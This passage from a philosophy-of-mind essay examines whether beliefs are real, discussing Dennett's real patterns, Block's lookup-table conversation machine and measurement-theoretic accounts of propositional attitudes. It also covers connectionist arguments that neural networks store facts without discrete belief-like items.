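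Their example closest to Churchland's concerns is a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which every unit is connected to every other. The network stores a set of patterns, and if it starts near one, it tends to settle into that pattern. For each stored pattern, a researcher can calculate an overlap, which is 1 if the present activity matches the pattern exactly, −1 if it is the exact opposite, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Each overlap is literally a projection of the network's state. Because the connection weights are built from the stored patterns, the input to each unit depends on the other units only through the overlaps, so the list of overlaps is closed.

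Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, tested further summaries of this kind in a network of 400 units. The network stored 24 patterns, which were the letters G, J and R in all their rotations and reflections. One summary kept the evidence for each letter and ignored its orientation. Such summaries predicted their own values 250 steps later substantially better than randomly chosen summaries of the same size did.

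So a few numbers projected from the activity of a neural network can obey laws of their own, which refutes any general argument that projections cannot. We can conclude much less about brains from this, because the designer of a Hopfield network chooses weights that guarantee the result, and nobody designed Ann's brain to guarantee laws about the sentences she accepts.

Closure by itself is also easy to satisfy. Rosas and colleagues point out that pure noise is closed, since nothing in the full state helps to predict it. A label that applies to every state is closed too. If an observer records only that Ann is a person, that record perfectly predicts future records but doesn't help predict whether she will take an umbrella. A defence of belief has to show that ascriptions are closed, or nearly so, and that we can use them to predict what people will do.

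### Dennett's noisy bars

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) quotes Churchland's projection passage with approval. He agrees that inner processes are far more complicated than the sentences people utter, and that beliefs look definite partly because words are separate items. But he concludes that beliefs are real, as long as talk about them predicts behaviour as well as it does.

Dennett's essay, reprinted in *Emergence* (Bedau and Humphreys 2008), uses six pictures, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed every row as alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, to make five black squares, and then added random errors. The error rate is 1% in D, 10% in B, 25% in A and C, 33% in E and 50% in F. Dennett calls the underlying pattern "bar code". It is obvious in D but absent from F, because reversing each dot with a probability of one half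 leaves only noise.

Dennett uses compression to test whether bar code is really there in A, where a quarter of the dots are wrong. Listing every dot in a picture takes 900 bits. One can instead transmit the words "bar code" and a list of exceptions. A pattern is real if some description of this second kind is shorter than the full list. With the most efficient code, the exceptions take on average about 70 bits in D, 420 in B, 730 in A and C, and 820 in E. In F they take 900, so mentioning the bars doesn't shorten the description.

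A pattern can pass the test even if nobody has noticed it. Expert chess players can recall a position from a real game after a glance but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random, while novices find both equally hard. The real positions contain patterns that novices look at but cannot see.

A real pattern in this sense can contain a lot of noise. Someone who knows the bar code in A and bets on each next dot will be right three times out of four. Churchland's claim that no laws hold for the attitudes then becomes a question of degree, and Dennett thinks the attitudes predict behavior very well. If you throw a brick at someone, anybody can predict that he will duck, but nobody could predict it by tracing light from the brick to his eyes and signals from there to his muscles.

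Churchland could answer that neuroscientists will find a much better pattern. Dennett grants that a description of every neuron would predict some of what folk psychologists now dismiss as noise. But he thinks such a description might be too cumbersome to use, and he regards Churchland's confidence that a better pattern will be found as a hunch. His reply is a fair defense of folk psychology's usefulness but a weaker defense of its truth, since a description can be convenient for people with limited time and still misrepresent what it describes.

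### Gliders and chess players

John Conway's Game of Life shows how something can be real at one level and absent from the rules of the level below. Each cell of a grid is on or off. At each step, a cell turns on or stays on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, keeps its current state if exactly two are on, and otherwise turns off or stays off. These rules determine everything that happens in the game.

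Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A glider is a group of five "on" cells that recovers its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. No cell moves, and gliders are not part of the rules, but an observer who sees one can predict where it will be in forty steps without calculating what any cell does, provided nothing gets in its way. Two grids can contain the same gliders in the same places and have different futures because of other "on" cells elsewhere, so a list of gliders is not strictly a closed description, though in open space it is effectively closed.

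Mathematicians have shown that one could build a universal computer out of gliders and similar objects. Dennett cites William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing version would need about 10<sup>13</sup> cells, which at a millimetre each would fill a screen about three kilometres across. Such a computer could play chess. An observer who worked out which streams of gliders stood for which moves could predict the next stream by asking what a good player would do, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

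The chess example makes a persuasive case for the value of the higher-level description. But someone designed the program, and whoever inspected it might well find parts that represent the board. Dennett needs patterns of belief to be real even where no inner part corresponds to them, so he uses another set of pictures. He starts with black dots scattered thickly around five positions and more thinly between them, with no edges. He then repeatedly picks a narrow vertical strip, three dots high, and makes all its dots the colour of the majority. After enough repetitions, fairly sharp bars appear. They look much like the bar code with added noise, although the process never started from clean bars.

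Fodor thought that the regularity in people's behaviour must come from equally regular sentence-like structures in the brain, with errors added later. The second set of pictures shows that the regularity need not come from such structures. The pictures do not show that Fodor was wrong about brains, and Dennett does not claim that they do.

### Interpreting Ella

Dennett and Davidson are the best-known interpretationists. Davidson started from radical interpretation, in which an interpreter arrives among people whose language he does not know. He has to work out what they mean and what they believe at the same time, from what they say and the circumstances in which they say it. He can begin only by assuming that they are mostly reasonable and mostly right about their surroundings. Dennett's "intentional stance" means treating a system as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what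 would serve its desires if its beliefs were true. On both views, the facts about belief lie in a pattern that interpretation reveals.

More than one pattern may fit the same behaviour. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses the bar code pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in those errors and gets only 5% wrong, but his calculations take much longer. Both get rich, because Jones makes up for his errors by placing more bets.

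Brown and Jones's rival interpretations of a woman called Ella are a harder case. The two men agree about most of her beliefs and desires but not all, so they sometimes make different predictions. Brown may predict that she will order steak when Jones predicts lobster. In Dennett's most serious example, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones does not. Each is sometimes right where the other is wrong, and neither can find anything in his failures that would improve his account. Dennett concludes that there may be no further fact about which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs. Davidson thought the differences mattered less, and compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales.

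This kind of rivalry requires noise. If both interpretations were exactly closed and both determined what Ella does, they could not make different predictions about what she orders. The better belief ascriptions predict what someone does, the less room there is for two incompatible sets of ascriptions. Dennett's conclusion is most plausible for the fine details of a person's outlook. It is least plausible for beliefs like Ann's about the rain, because any interpreter who left that belief out would soon lose money.

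The compression test may also be too easy to pass. One can split the same data into pattern and noise in many ways, and if every saving of a few bits counts as a real pattern, calling beliefs real patterns tells us little about them. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to translate its physical states into the pattern's terms. An interpretation that needs a long list of special cases would fail, even if it yielded the right predictions.

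### A machine with the wrong insides

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine meant to show that a system's beliefs depend on more than how it behaves and would behave. If they depended only on that, the system's insides could be almost anything.

The machine takes part in typed conversations that last up to an hour. People could type only finitely many strings of sentences in that time. Block imagines a team of programmers who list all the strings in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by deciding what a particular person would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine picks a string that begins with it and prints the string's second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine picks a string that begins with those three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on. It can respond sensibly to anything the judge might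 type. Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

Block uses the example against the behaviourist view that intelligence is a capacity to respond sensibly, but it also poses a problem for interpretationism. The best way to make sense of the machine's replies is to ascribe Aunt Bertha's beliefs to it. If the programmers have done their work well, those ascriptions will predict its replies about as accurately as they would predict hers. So if Block is right about the machine, closure, or near-closure, is not enough for having beliefs.

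One reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block himself works through an estimate of 10<sup>1500</sup> strings for an hour's conversation, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is, so a merely possible counterexample is enough. That answer works against a definition of intelligence, but less well against Dennett, who is mostly concerned with which patterns exist in the actual world and how we find them. Any actual system that converses as well as Aunt Bertha must do something cleverer than look up its answers.

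The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially. An interpretationist could add the condition that a system has beliefs only if it produces its behaviour without such a search. Block points out that this concedes his main point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thinks the condition is either too weak or too strong. If the system only has to delay exponential growth for long enough, some version of his machine might pass, and if it has to avoid that growth altogether, human beings might fail.

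*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that Block has misidentified what is wrong with the machine, and that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. Its behaviour might differ from an intelligent person's when it talks about the present, since the programmers finished their list before the conversation began. Block answers that an intelligent castaway would not know this week's news either. He also extends the example to a robot whose programmers have listed every possible sequence of sensory stimulation. If that robot is possible, it is hard to see what difference in behaviour would remain.

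Most people will probably agree with Block that the machine does not think. But he says he is excluding only one kind of inner process, not requiring all thinkers to share another kind. Martians who behaved as we do could be intelligent even if their brains worked very differently. An interpretationist can therefore deny that a machine relying on stored answers thinks, and still deny that Ann's belief about the rain is a separate item in her head. Block also imagines a computer that simulates a philosopher particle by particle, and he doubts that it would be doing philosophy. That verdict is much easier to resist, because one could equally say that neurons only exchange signals and don't do philosophy.

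### Useful fictions

Fictionalists think that belief ascriptions are useful but don't have to be true. In *Mind as Metaphor* (2023), Adam Toon argues that talk of an inner world of beliefs is a metaphor that draws on things outside the head, especially spoken and written sentences. On this view, when people say that Ann believes it is raining, they convey something about her behavior by speaking as if she had the sentence "It is raining" inside her. Tamás Demeter, another mental fictionalist, also thinks that ascriptions can make sense of what people do without reporting facts about inner states.

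An ascription can be informative without being literally true, as can the remark that the sea is furious. Fictionalism has an advantage over eliminativism because it explains why a false theory would be worth keeping. It also fits Sellars's story about Jones rather well. Jones modelled thoughts on speech, and if there turn out to be no speech-like inner episodes, his neighbours could keep talking as if there were.

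The fictionalist and Dennett disagree less than one might expect from their labels. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are strictly speaking false but useful simplifications, while Fred Dretske objected that they are perfectly real. Dennett himself contrasts centres of gravity with his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but of no use to anyone. If saying that Ann believes something means only that her behaviour fits a certain pattern, and it does fit, there is no need to call the ascription a fiction. But if it means that she has a particular kind of inner state, the ascription could be false however useful it is. So the disagreement is largely about what people mean when they say that someone believes something.

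Fictionalists still have to explain why this fiction works so well. Richard Rorty, on Dennett's reading, might say that its success consists in people agreeing that it succeeds. Dennett answers that astrologers also agree with one another, but no one has got rich by betting on their predictions. Toon does not need Rorty's view, since he can say that the behaviour the metaphor describes is real.

Causation is harder for the fictionalist. Dennett imagines a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. It will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its colour and typeface will matter much less than what passers-by take it to mean. Dennett thinks that anyone who has found such a pattern, and can test it by changing the sign, has found a cause. The fictionalist has to say that talk of belief picks out the real cause only indirectly. That may be true, but then he has to say what that cause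 is. He also has to explain pretending, or speaking "as if", without treating it as another propositional attitude.

### What belief would have to do

Belief is not exactly closed, since a fever or a blow to the head can change what Ann does next without first changing what she believes or wants. It is more useful to ask how nearly closed it is, under what conditions, and for how long.

The states (0, 1) and (1, 1) suggest a test. A psychologist would look for pairs of people, or one person at two times, with the same relevant beliefs and desires, held equally strongly, but with other inner differences, and then give both the same news. If they usually formed the same new beliefs and did the same things, the attitudes would be nearly closed over that period. If they often diverged, the attitudes would be more like y.

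How Ann formed her belief would also have to make little difference to what she does. Suppose she hears rain on the roof and her neighbour reads a forecast. They may differ in how sure they are and in what else they have learned, and a folk psychologist can take account of both. But if they still behaved differently once these were equal, something other than their attitudes would be affecting their behaviour.

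A defender could respond to failures by adding to the description, as the observer of y did by remembering an earlier reading. The defender could legitimately add more beliefs, stronger or weaker desires, and facts about what Ann used to think, but not her blood sugar or the strength of particular synapses. A description that needed those would no longer be in terms of belief and desire.

The psychologist would also need a baseline. Rosas compared his summaries with random ones of the same size. Belief ascriptions should at least do better than random summaries, and better than rules that mention no attitudes, such as the rule that people who say they will be on a flight usually are. Otherwise, their success would be evidence that human behaviour is fairly regular, not that belief is the right way to describe it.

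Nobody can record the complete state of Ann's brain, and Rosas and colleagues warn that their methods are difficult to apply to data from large systems. A psychologist can therefore check only some of the inner differences that might matter in a person. Artificial networks allow a more direct test, because a researcher can record the activity of every unit, change it and run the network again.

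## Are propositions in belief sentences like numbers on a scale?

According to the measurement view, the that-clause in "Ann believes that it is raining" works like the number in "the bag of rice weighs two kilograms." The number picks out the bag's weight by its place on a scale, and the weight is real even though there is no 2 inside the bag. The that-clause likewise picks out a state of Ann by its place on a kind of scale, so the ascription can be true, and can help predict what she does, even if nothing in her head resembles a sentence.

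### From masses to beliefs

Churchland made the comparison in a book in 1979 and again in his 1981 paper. He sets "believes that p" beside "has a mass of n kilograms", which he calls a "numerical attitude". Neither phrase describes anything until someone fills in the blank, with a proposition in one case and a number in the other. Because the blanks can take any proposition or any number, one can also state general laws:

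- If a body has mass m and a net force f acts on it, it accelerates at f/m.
- If someone believes that p, and believes that if p then q, then, barring confusion, distraction and so on, he believes that q.

A net force of 10 newtons gives a 2-kilogram rock an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared. We find the answer by dividing 10 by 2, but the rock does no division. Similarly, suppose Ann believes that it is raining and that the match is off if it is raining. We can use logic to work out that she probably believes the match is off.

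Churchland took the parallel to show that folk psychology has the structure of a physical theory, and so could be false like one. Others used it to defend belief. According to *Measurement‐Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011), Hartry Field, Robert Stalnaker, Dennett and Davidson began to make similar comparisons in the late 1970s and early 1980s. In *Inquiry* (1984), Stalnaker used the comparison to answer a worry about how a physical creature could be related to an abstract object like a proposition. A stone's weight relates it to a number, and this isn't mysterious because weights have a structure that numbers share.

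In 1989 Davidson used the analogy against the idea that a believer must have a special object before his mind. The grammar of "Paul believes that p" seems to relate Paul to a thing, and philosophers had assumed that Paul must grasp this thing to know what he thinks. Davidson replied that only the person ascribing the belief has to pick out the thing. We can truly say that Sebastian believes Naples is north of San Francisco, even if Sebastian knows no English. We use the English sentence to specify his belief, as we use a number to specify an object's weight.

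*The Semantic Reading of Propositionality and Its Relation to Cognitive-Representational Explanations* (Glauer 2015) distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of the view. The weaker version, which Glauer finds in Churchland and Davidson, says that ascriptions use propositions to describe properties of a person. The stronger version says that ascriptions really are measurements and that one can state a formal theory of them. Matthews outlined an account of the stronger kind in *The measure of mind* (1994) and developed it at length in a 2007 book of the same title. Judging whether it works requires knowing what a theory of measurement must contain.

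### What a scale has to preserve

We can compare the weights of stones using a balance with two pans. If we put stone a in one pan and stone b in the other, and a's pan does not rise, then a is at least as heavy as b. We can also combine stones by putting them in the same pan. None of this requires numbers. The stones, the comparison and the combination make up an empirical structure.

Weighing assigns each stone a number φ in such a way that

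a is at least as heavy as b if and only if φ(a) ≥ φ(b), and
φ(a and b together) = φ(a) + φ(b).

A map that preserves relations like this is called a homomorphism. It lets us do arithmetic instead of working with the stones. A representation theorem gives conditions under which such a map exists. For weights, the comparison must be transitive, so if a is at least as heavy as b, and b as c, then a is at least as heavy as c. Adding the same stone to both pans must not change the result. Enough copies of the lightest stone must eventually outweigh the heaviest. These conditions and the few others like them all concern the stones.

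A uniqueness result shows that any two maps meeting the two conditions above differ only by a constant factor, as kilograms and pounds do. So it is a fact about two stones that one weighs twice as much as the other, but the heavier one gets the number 2 only because of the unit we chose.

The usual temperature scales depend more on convention, since their zero points also differ. As Glauer points out, a day at 28°C is not twice as warm as a day at 14°C. In Fahrenheit the two temperatures are 82.4° and 57.2°, and the first number is no longer twice the second. Ratios between differences are the same on both scales, so the rise from 14°C to 28°C is twice the rise from 7°C to 14°C in Fahrenheit too.

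Even the use of addition is partly a choice. Someone could assign 2 to a one-kilogram stone, 4 to a two-kilogram stone and 8 to a three-kilogram stone, and multiply where we add. Their predictions about which stones will balance would be as accurate as ours. We can therefore use a uniqueness result to identify what is conventional only after we have chosen which numerical operations represent which physical ones.

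### What plays these parts for belief?

Glauer explains that in Matthews's proposal, the empirical structure consists of a person's psychological states and the causal relations between them. Propositions take the place of numbers, and logical and evidential relations take the place of addition and order.

The sound of rain, for instance, tends to produce a certain state in Ann. Together with a second state, that state tends to produce a third, and together with one of her desires, it tends to make her fetch an umbrella. We label the first state "it is raining", the second "if it is raining, the match is off" and the third "the match is off". These are good labels if what the states cause generally matches what the propositions entail or support. No label is right by itself, just as the number five doesn't fit a particular length until we have chosen a scale.

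It is harder to say what is conventional in belief reports, though the choice of language clearly is. A French speaker who reports Ann's belief with "il pleut" differs from us only as someone who weighs things in pounds differs from someone who uses kilograms. Davidson thought that much more than this is conventional. Suppose an interpreter takes Joan's word "Rome" to refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and her phrase "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. He then takes her sentence "Rome is a city in Italy" to mean that the area south of Rome is 100 miles south of an Italian city. Her sentence is true on his interpretation in exactly the same circumstances as on the usual one. If he reinterprets all her other words to match, nothing she says or does will count against his interpretation. He will go wrong only if he mixes the two schemes, as we would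 if we compared a Fahrenheit reading with a Celsius one.

If Davidson is right, an ascription to Joan fixes how her belief relates to other beliefs and to the circumstances in which it would be true, but not what her individual words or thoughts stand for. On the measurement view, the many people who will feel sure that Joan is thinking about Rome need an argument for this, because their feeling might come from always using the same scale.

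There is no established theorem for ordinary belief that would settle the matter. Matthews informally sketches a representation theorem and discusses when two ascriptions attribute the same attitude. There are, however, proven theorems for degrees of belief.

### Measuring Ann's confidence

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* warns against thinking of credences as little numbers written in the head. If Ann's credence in rain is 0.6, this must be true because of facts about her that do not involve the number 0.6. *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (Elliott 2024) describes two main approaches to finding these facts. Epistemic approaches use only relations between beliefs, such as being more confident of one thing than of another. Decision-theoretic approaches use the way beliefs and desires together produce preferences.

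We can't learn much about a person's credence from a few comparisons of confidence. If we know only that Ann is more confident of rain than of no rain, her credence in rain could be 0.6 or 0.9. We learn more by comparing her confidence in rain with her confidence in the results of coin tosses. If she is less confident of rain than of getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin, her credence in rain is below 0.75.

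The British philosopher Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 how to get both credences and utilities, which are numerical strengths of desire, from preferences alone. In simplified form, his method goes like this:

1. Find an event that Ann does not care about in itself, such as a coin landing heads. Offer her a choice between staying dry if it lands heads and getting wet if it lands tails, or the reverse. If she prefers being dry but does not mind which bet she gets, her credence in heads is one half.
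2. Give getting wet a utility of 0, and staying dry with her hands free a utility of 8. Anything she values exactly as much as an even chance of these two has a utility of 4. Anything she values as much as an even chance of 4 and 8 has a utility of 6. Suppose that staying dry but having to carry an umbrella is worth 6 to her.
3. Leaving the umbrella at home is a bet on the weather, which gives her 8 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Find something she values exactly as much as this bet. If its utility is 3.2, her credence in dry weather must be 3.2/8, or 0.4, and her credence in rain is 0.6.

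Ann will therefore take the umbrella, since 6 is more than 3.2.

The American statistician Leonard Savage proved a more general theorem in 1954. His empirical structure is a person's preferences between acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to possible states of the world. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and they must obey the sure-thing principle, which means that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, changing that shared outcome must not reverse the preference between them. Other conditions make the value of an outcome independent of the state it occurs in, and ensure that the states can be divided finely enough to determine each probability. If all the conditions hold, there is a probability function P and a utility function u such that the person prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. An act's expected utility is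 the sum, over all states, of P(state) × u(outcome in that state).

These conditions are demanding. Ann needs a preference about an act that leaves her dry if it rains and soaks her if it doesn't, which she has probably never thought about. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices between lotteries in which many people violate the sure-thing principle. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, objects that the standard theorems make strong assumptions about rationality, in particular that people maximise expected utility. People who don't meet these assumptions surely still have degrees of belief.

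The theorem also does not prove that Ann calculates expected utilities, or that her credences are just patterns in her choices. Elliott, who prefers the decision-theoretic approach, distinguishes how we measure belief from what belief is. We could measure mass and velocity through their joint effect on momentum without concluding that mass depends on momentum.

### Different numbers, same choices

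Savage proved that P is unique and that u is unique except for its zero and unit, like a temperature scale. If we double all Ann's utilities and add 5, taking the umbrella has a utility of 17 and leaving it 11.4, and she still takes it. So saying that she wants one thing twice as much as another is meaningless unless we have an independent reason to put the zero in a particular place.

P is unique only if we also assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Without this assumption, we can change the probabilities and utilities together. The second description of Ann below triples every utility in rainy states, halves every utility in dry ones, and adjusts her credences to compensate.

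| | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First description: credence** | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave it | 0 | 8 | 3.2 |
| **Second description: credence** | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Take the umbrella | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Leave it | 0 | 4 | 3.2 |

On the first description, Ann expects rain. On the second, she doubts it will rain, but cares six times as much about what happens to her in the rain as about the same thing in dry weather. Every act, however strange, gets the same expected utility on both descriptions, so no choice between acts could show which description is right.

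If the second description is right, Ann should be surprised when it rains and should say, if asked, that it will probably stay dry. A psychologist who includes these facts in the empirical structure can tell the two descriptions apart, so they differ by more than a choice of unit, such as kilograms or pounds. A choice between descriptions may look conventional only because the measurer has left out something relevant.

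In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Zynda (2000) describes a different kind of freedom. Unless we simply assume that people maximise expected utility, the same preferences are also consistent with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. For example, we could multiply each of Ann's credences by 9 and add 1. Her degree of belief in rain is then 6.4, and in no rain 4.6. These add up to 11, although certainty on this scale is only 10. If we also change the rule to subtract 1 from each degree before multiplying by the utility, taking the umbrella scores 54 and leaving it scores 28.8. Both totals are nine times what they were, so Ann makes the same choice.

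I don't think the new scale gives Ann different beliefs. She is still more confident of rain than of no rain, and the scale looks more like the one that multiplies weights instead of adding them. But it does mean that the theorem alone doesn't show that her degrees of belief must really obey the probability laws. They obey them on one scale, which we may have good reasons to prefer.

### Can anything be measured this way?

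The most worrying objection is that a mapping may be too easy to find. Glauer himself says that "homomorphisms abound", and that the structure of propositions could be mapped even onto the course of the sun and the stars. If so, we would learn very little about Ann from the fact that her brain can be mapped to propositions.

If we give every book in a library a random number and say that one book "outranks" another when its number is higher, the numbers preserve the outranking relation, but only because we used them to define it. Weighing is different because a balance tips toward the heavier stone whether or not anyone has written a number on it. A measurement theory of belief also needs relations that we can identify independently of the labels, such as one state tending to cause another. The labels must also keep working for states and situations that we did not use when we assigned them.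 These restrictions make it quite hard to find a useful mapping for the stars.

It is still unclear which relations to use. Matthews holds that ascriptions represent internal states that have causal effects. Glauer accepts the stronger version of the measurement view but doubts that ascriptions map the internal organisation of the mind. He suspects that they measure structures of observable behaviour and give us a standard way to sum up what someone has seen and been told, and what he is aiming at. For example, we can tell that an adult knows the Earth is roughly a sphere without finding out when he learned it.

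This matters for whether ascriptions describe inner states. On Glauer's suggestion, an ascription could be as objective as a weight and still describe the inside of a person only indirectly, as whatever produces that behaviour. That would bring the measurement view close to interpretationism. Matthews's version is bolder, and someone who looked inside Ann could in principle show it to be false.

### Why do beliefs follow logic?

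The "Received View", as Matthews calls it, is a computational form of representationalism. In Fodor's version, the inner representations are like sentences. It is attractive partly because it explains why causal relations between thoughts so often parallel logical relations between propositions. If Ann has inner sentences, her brain can apply rules to them according to their form, as a computer does, and the results will follow logically even if no part of her brain understands logic.

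The measurement theorist can reply that the parallel is what makes the mapping possible, as it is with weights. But physicists can also explain why weights add up, whereas labeling Ann's states with propositions doesn't explain why they follow logic as well as they do. She must have some mechanism that makes them do so, and inner sentences are one serious candidate. In the chapter *Troubles with the Received View* (2007), Matthews criticizes both this explanatory argument and the argument that cognitive science supports the Received View by presupposing it. Even if he is right, he has only removed some reasons for believing in inner sentences, and the mechanism still needs an explanation.

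The parallel is also far from perfect. Any belief has infinitely many logical consequences, and Ann does not draw most of them. A balance may also fail to detect any difference between neighboring stones in a long row, although the last is plainly heavier than the first. We blame the balance for this and keep the theory that equality of weight is transitive. But when Ann misses a consequence of what she believes, the failure is hers, and an accurate measurement should record it.

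How serious this is depends on what we use as the scale. Stalnaker takes a proposition to be the set of possible worlds in which it is true. On this view, two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express the same proposition, so someone who believes one believes the other, however hard it is to prove their equivalence. Sentences make finer distinctions, but they also have features that may correspond to nothing in Ann. Seven is prime, but this doesn't make a seven-kilogram bag of rice prime. Similarly, we can't conclude from the three words in "It is raining" that Ann's belief has three parts. We need experiments to find out whether her thoughts are built from reusable parts at all.

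### Numbers do not break shelves

Propositions are abstract, and it is hard to see how anything abstract could make Ann pick up an umbrella. The measurement view has a good answer, which is that Ann's state moves her arm and the proposition only identifies that state. In the same way, a pole's length can stop it from fitting in a rack, and the number of centimetres only identifies that length.

A measurement can be useful even when people are wrong about what it measures. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley tested the quality of air by mixing it with another gas and noting how much the volume shrank. He thought the result showed how much phlogiston the air contained, but it depended on the oxygen. His readings still put samples of air in roughly the right order, though there was no phlogiston. An eliminativist can say that belief ascriptions are likewise informative even though there are no beliefs.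 The defender's best reply is that "Ann believes that it is raining" commits us to much less than Priestley's theory did. On Matthews's account, an ascription has only minimal implications about how the brain computes. But that also means we learn little about the brain's computations from a true ascription.

The view also leaves open whether each belief is a separate cause. Suppose a shelf that can hold 20 kilograms breaks under a bag that weighs 25. The bag's weight caused the break, but no single item in the bag weighs 25 kilograms. Ann's belief could similarly be a real cause of what she does without being a distinct part of her brain. Or it could be like a single heavy tin, which someone could take out of the bag without disturbing the rest.

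## Must each belief be a separate cause, and can a neural network meet that demand?

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that people ordinarily think of beliefs as separate items that someone can gain or lose one at a time. They noted that some neural networks store information without such items, and concluded that if human memory works like those networks, there are no beliefs.

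Churchland had attacked folk psychology's record as a whole. This argument concerns one assumption people make about beliefs, which seems to fail in a certain kind of system.

### Alice's two reasons

Ramsey and colleagues find three assumptions in everyday talk about propositional attitudes, which they together call "propositional modularity". The first is that attitudes have content, and that people can generalise about them by their content. For example, people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby. The second is that attitudes are causally efficacious, meaning that they help to produce other attitudes and eventually behaviour. The third, on which the argument mostly depends, is that attitudes are functionally discrete. A belief is functionally discrete if it can be gained, lost or active separately from the person's other beliefs.

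Suppose Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Most people would find this possible. Henry had to know something about cars and refrigerators to have the belief, but he can lose it and keep that knowledge. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that losing one belief usually means losing a few closely related ones. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, for example, he also forgets that he unplugged something.

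Alice's case is harder. She wants to send some e-mails and believes she can do so from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes that he is there. Either reason would be enough for her to go. She may go only because she wants to see her assistant, even though she would have gone to send the e-mails if he had been away. Similarly, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler claim that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he infers that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and people assume that there is normally a fact about which beliefs he used.

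So functional discreteness involves two demands. Henry must be able to lose one belief without losing the rest, and Alice's reasons must be able to cause her actions separately. A system might meet the first demand and fail the second.

Many older models of memory meet both requirements. In a semantic network like those Allan Collins and Ross Quillian developed, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A researcher can delete the node for "Cats have paws" without changing the rest, and can check whether a particular search through the network ever reached it.

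### Sixteen facts about animals

Ramsey and colleagues built a different sort of network, which consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, which determines how strongly the unit at one end excites or inhibits the unit at the other. Units can also have a bias, a constant that raises or lowers their activity. Network A had 16 input units, one output unit and four hidden units in between. The input was a string of sixteen 1s and 0s, half for the animal and half for the feature. Four of the propositions looked like this:

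| Proposition | Animal | Feature | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Dogs have paws | 11000011 | 00110011 | true |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | false |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

They trained Network A on sixteen propositions, ten true and six false, using backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the output error. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two propositions outside the training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

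According to Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the weights are a network's "only form of memory", so the information that dogs have fur must be there. But no single weight stores it. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, "Dogs have fur" sends activity through 36 weights. Most of these also carry activity for "Dogs have paws", because the two codes share six of their eight 1s. The hidden units don't stand for familiar concepts such as fur or dogs either. Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) describes models of this kind as working with features finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use.

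Network B was trained the same way, with one more proposition, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, this would have added one node. Ramsey and colleagues report that the differences between Networks A and B were "many and widespread", and that none of them corresponded to the added fact.

We can't infer from these effects of retraining that a fact is impossible to add separately. Training normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions could also differ throughout. And "Fish have eggs" would be easy to add to Network A by hand. The ninth input unit is on for that proposition and off for all sixteen of the original ones. Someone could change just the four weights leading out of that unit so that "Fish have eggs" produced the same hidden activity as "Dogs have fur", and therefore the answer "true". The sixteen original answers wouldn't change,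 because a unit that is off doesn't affect the hidden units. This method relies on how the propositions happen to be coded, and it wouldn't work for a proposition whose active input units are all also on for other propositions.

### Two memories in four weights

An even smaller network shows how the same weights can hold two memories at once. It has two inputs and two outputs, and each output is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. It should respond to (1, 1) with (4, 2), and to (1, −1) with (2, −4). These weights do both:

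| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **To output 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **To output 2** | −1 | 3 |

For the input (1, 1), the outputs are 3 + 1 = 4 and −1 + 3 = 2. For (1, −1), they are 3 − 1 = 2 and −1 − 3 = −4. Both responses use all four weights, so neither is stored in its own separate weights, an arrangement called superposed storage.

The weights are nonetheless the sum of two simpler sets. With a semicolon between the rows,

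(3, 1; −1, 3) = (2, 2; 1, 1) + (1, −1; −2, 2).

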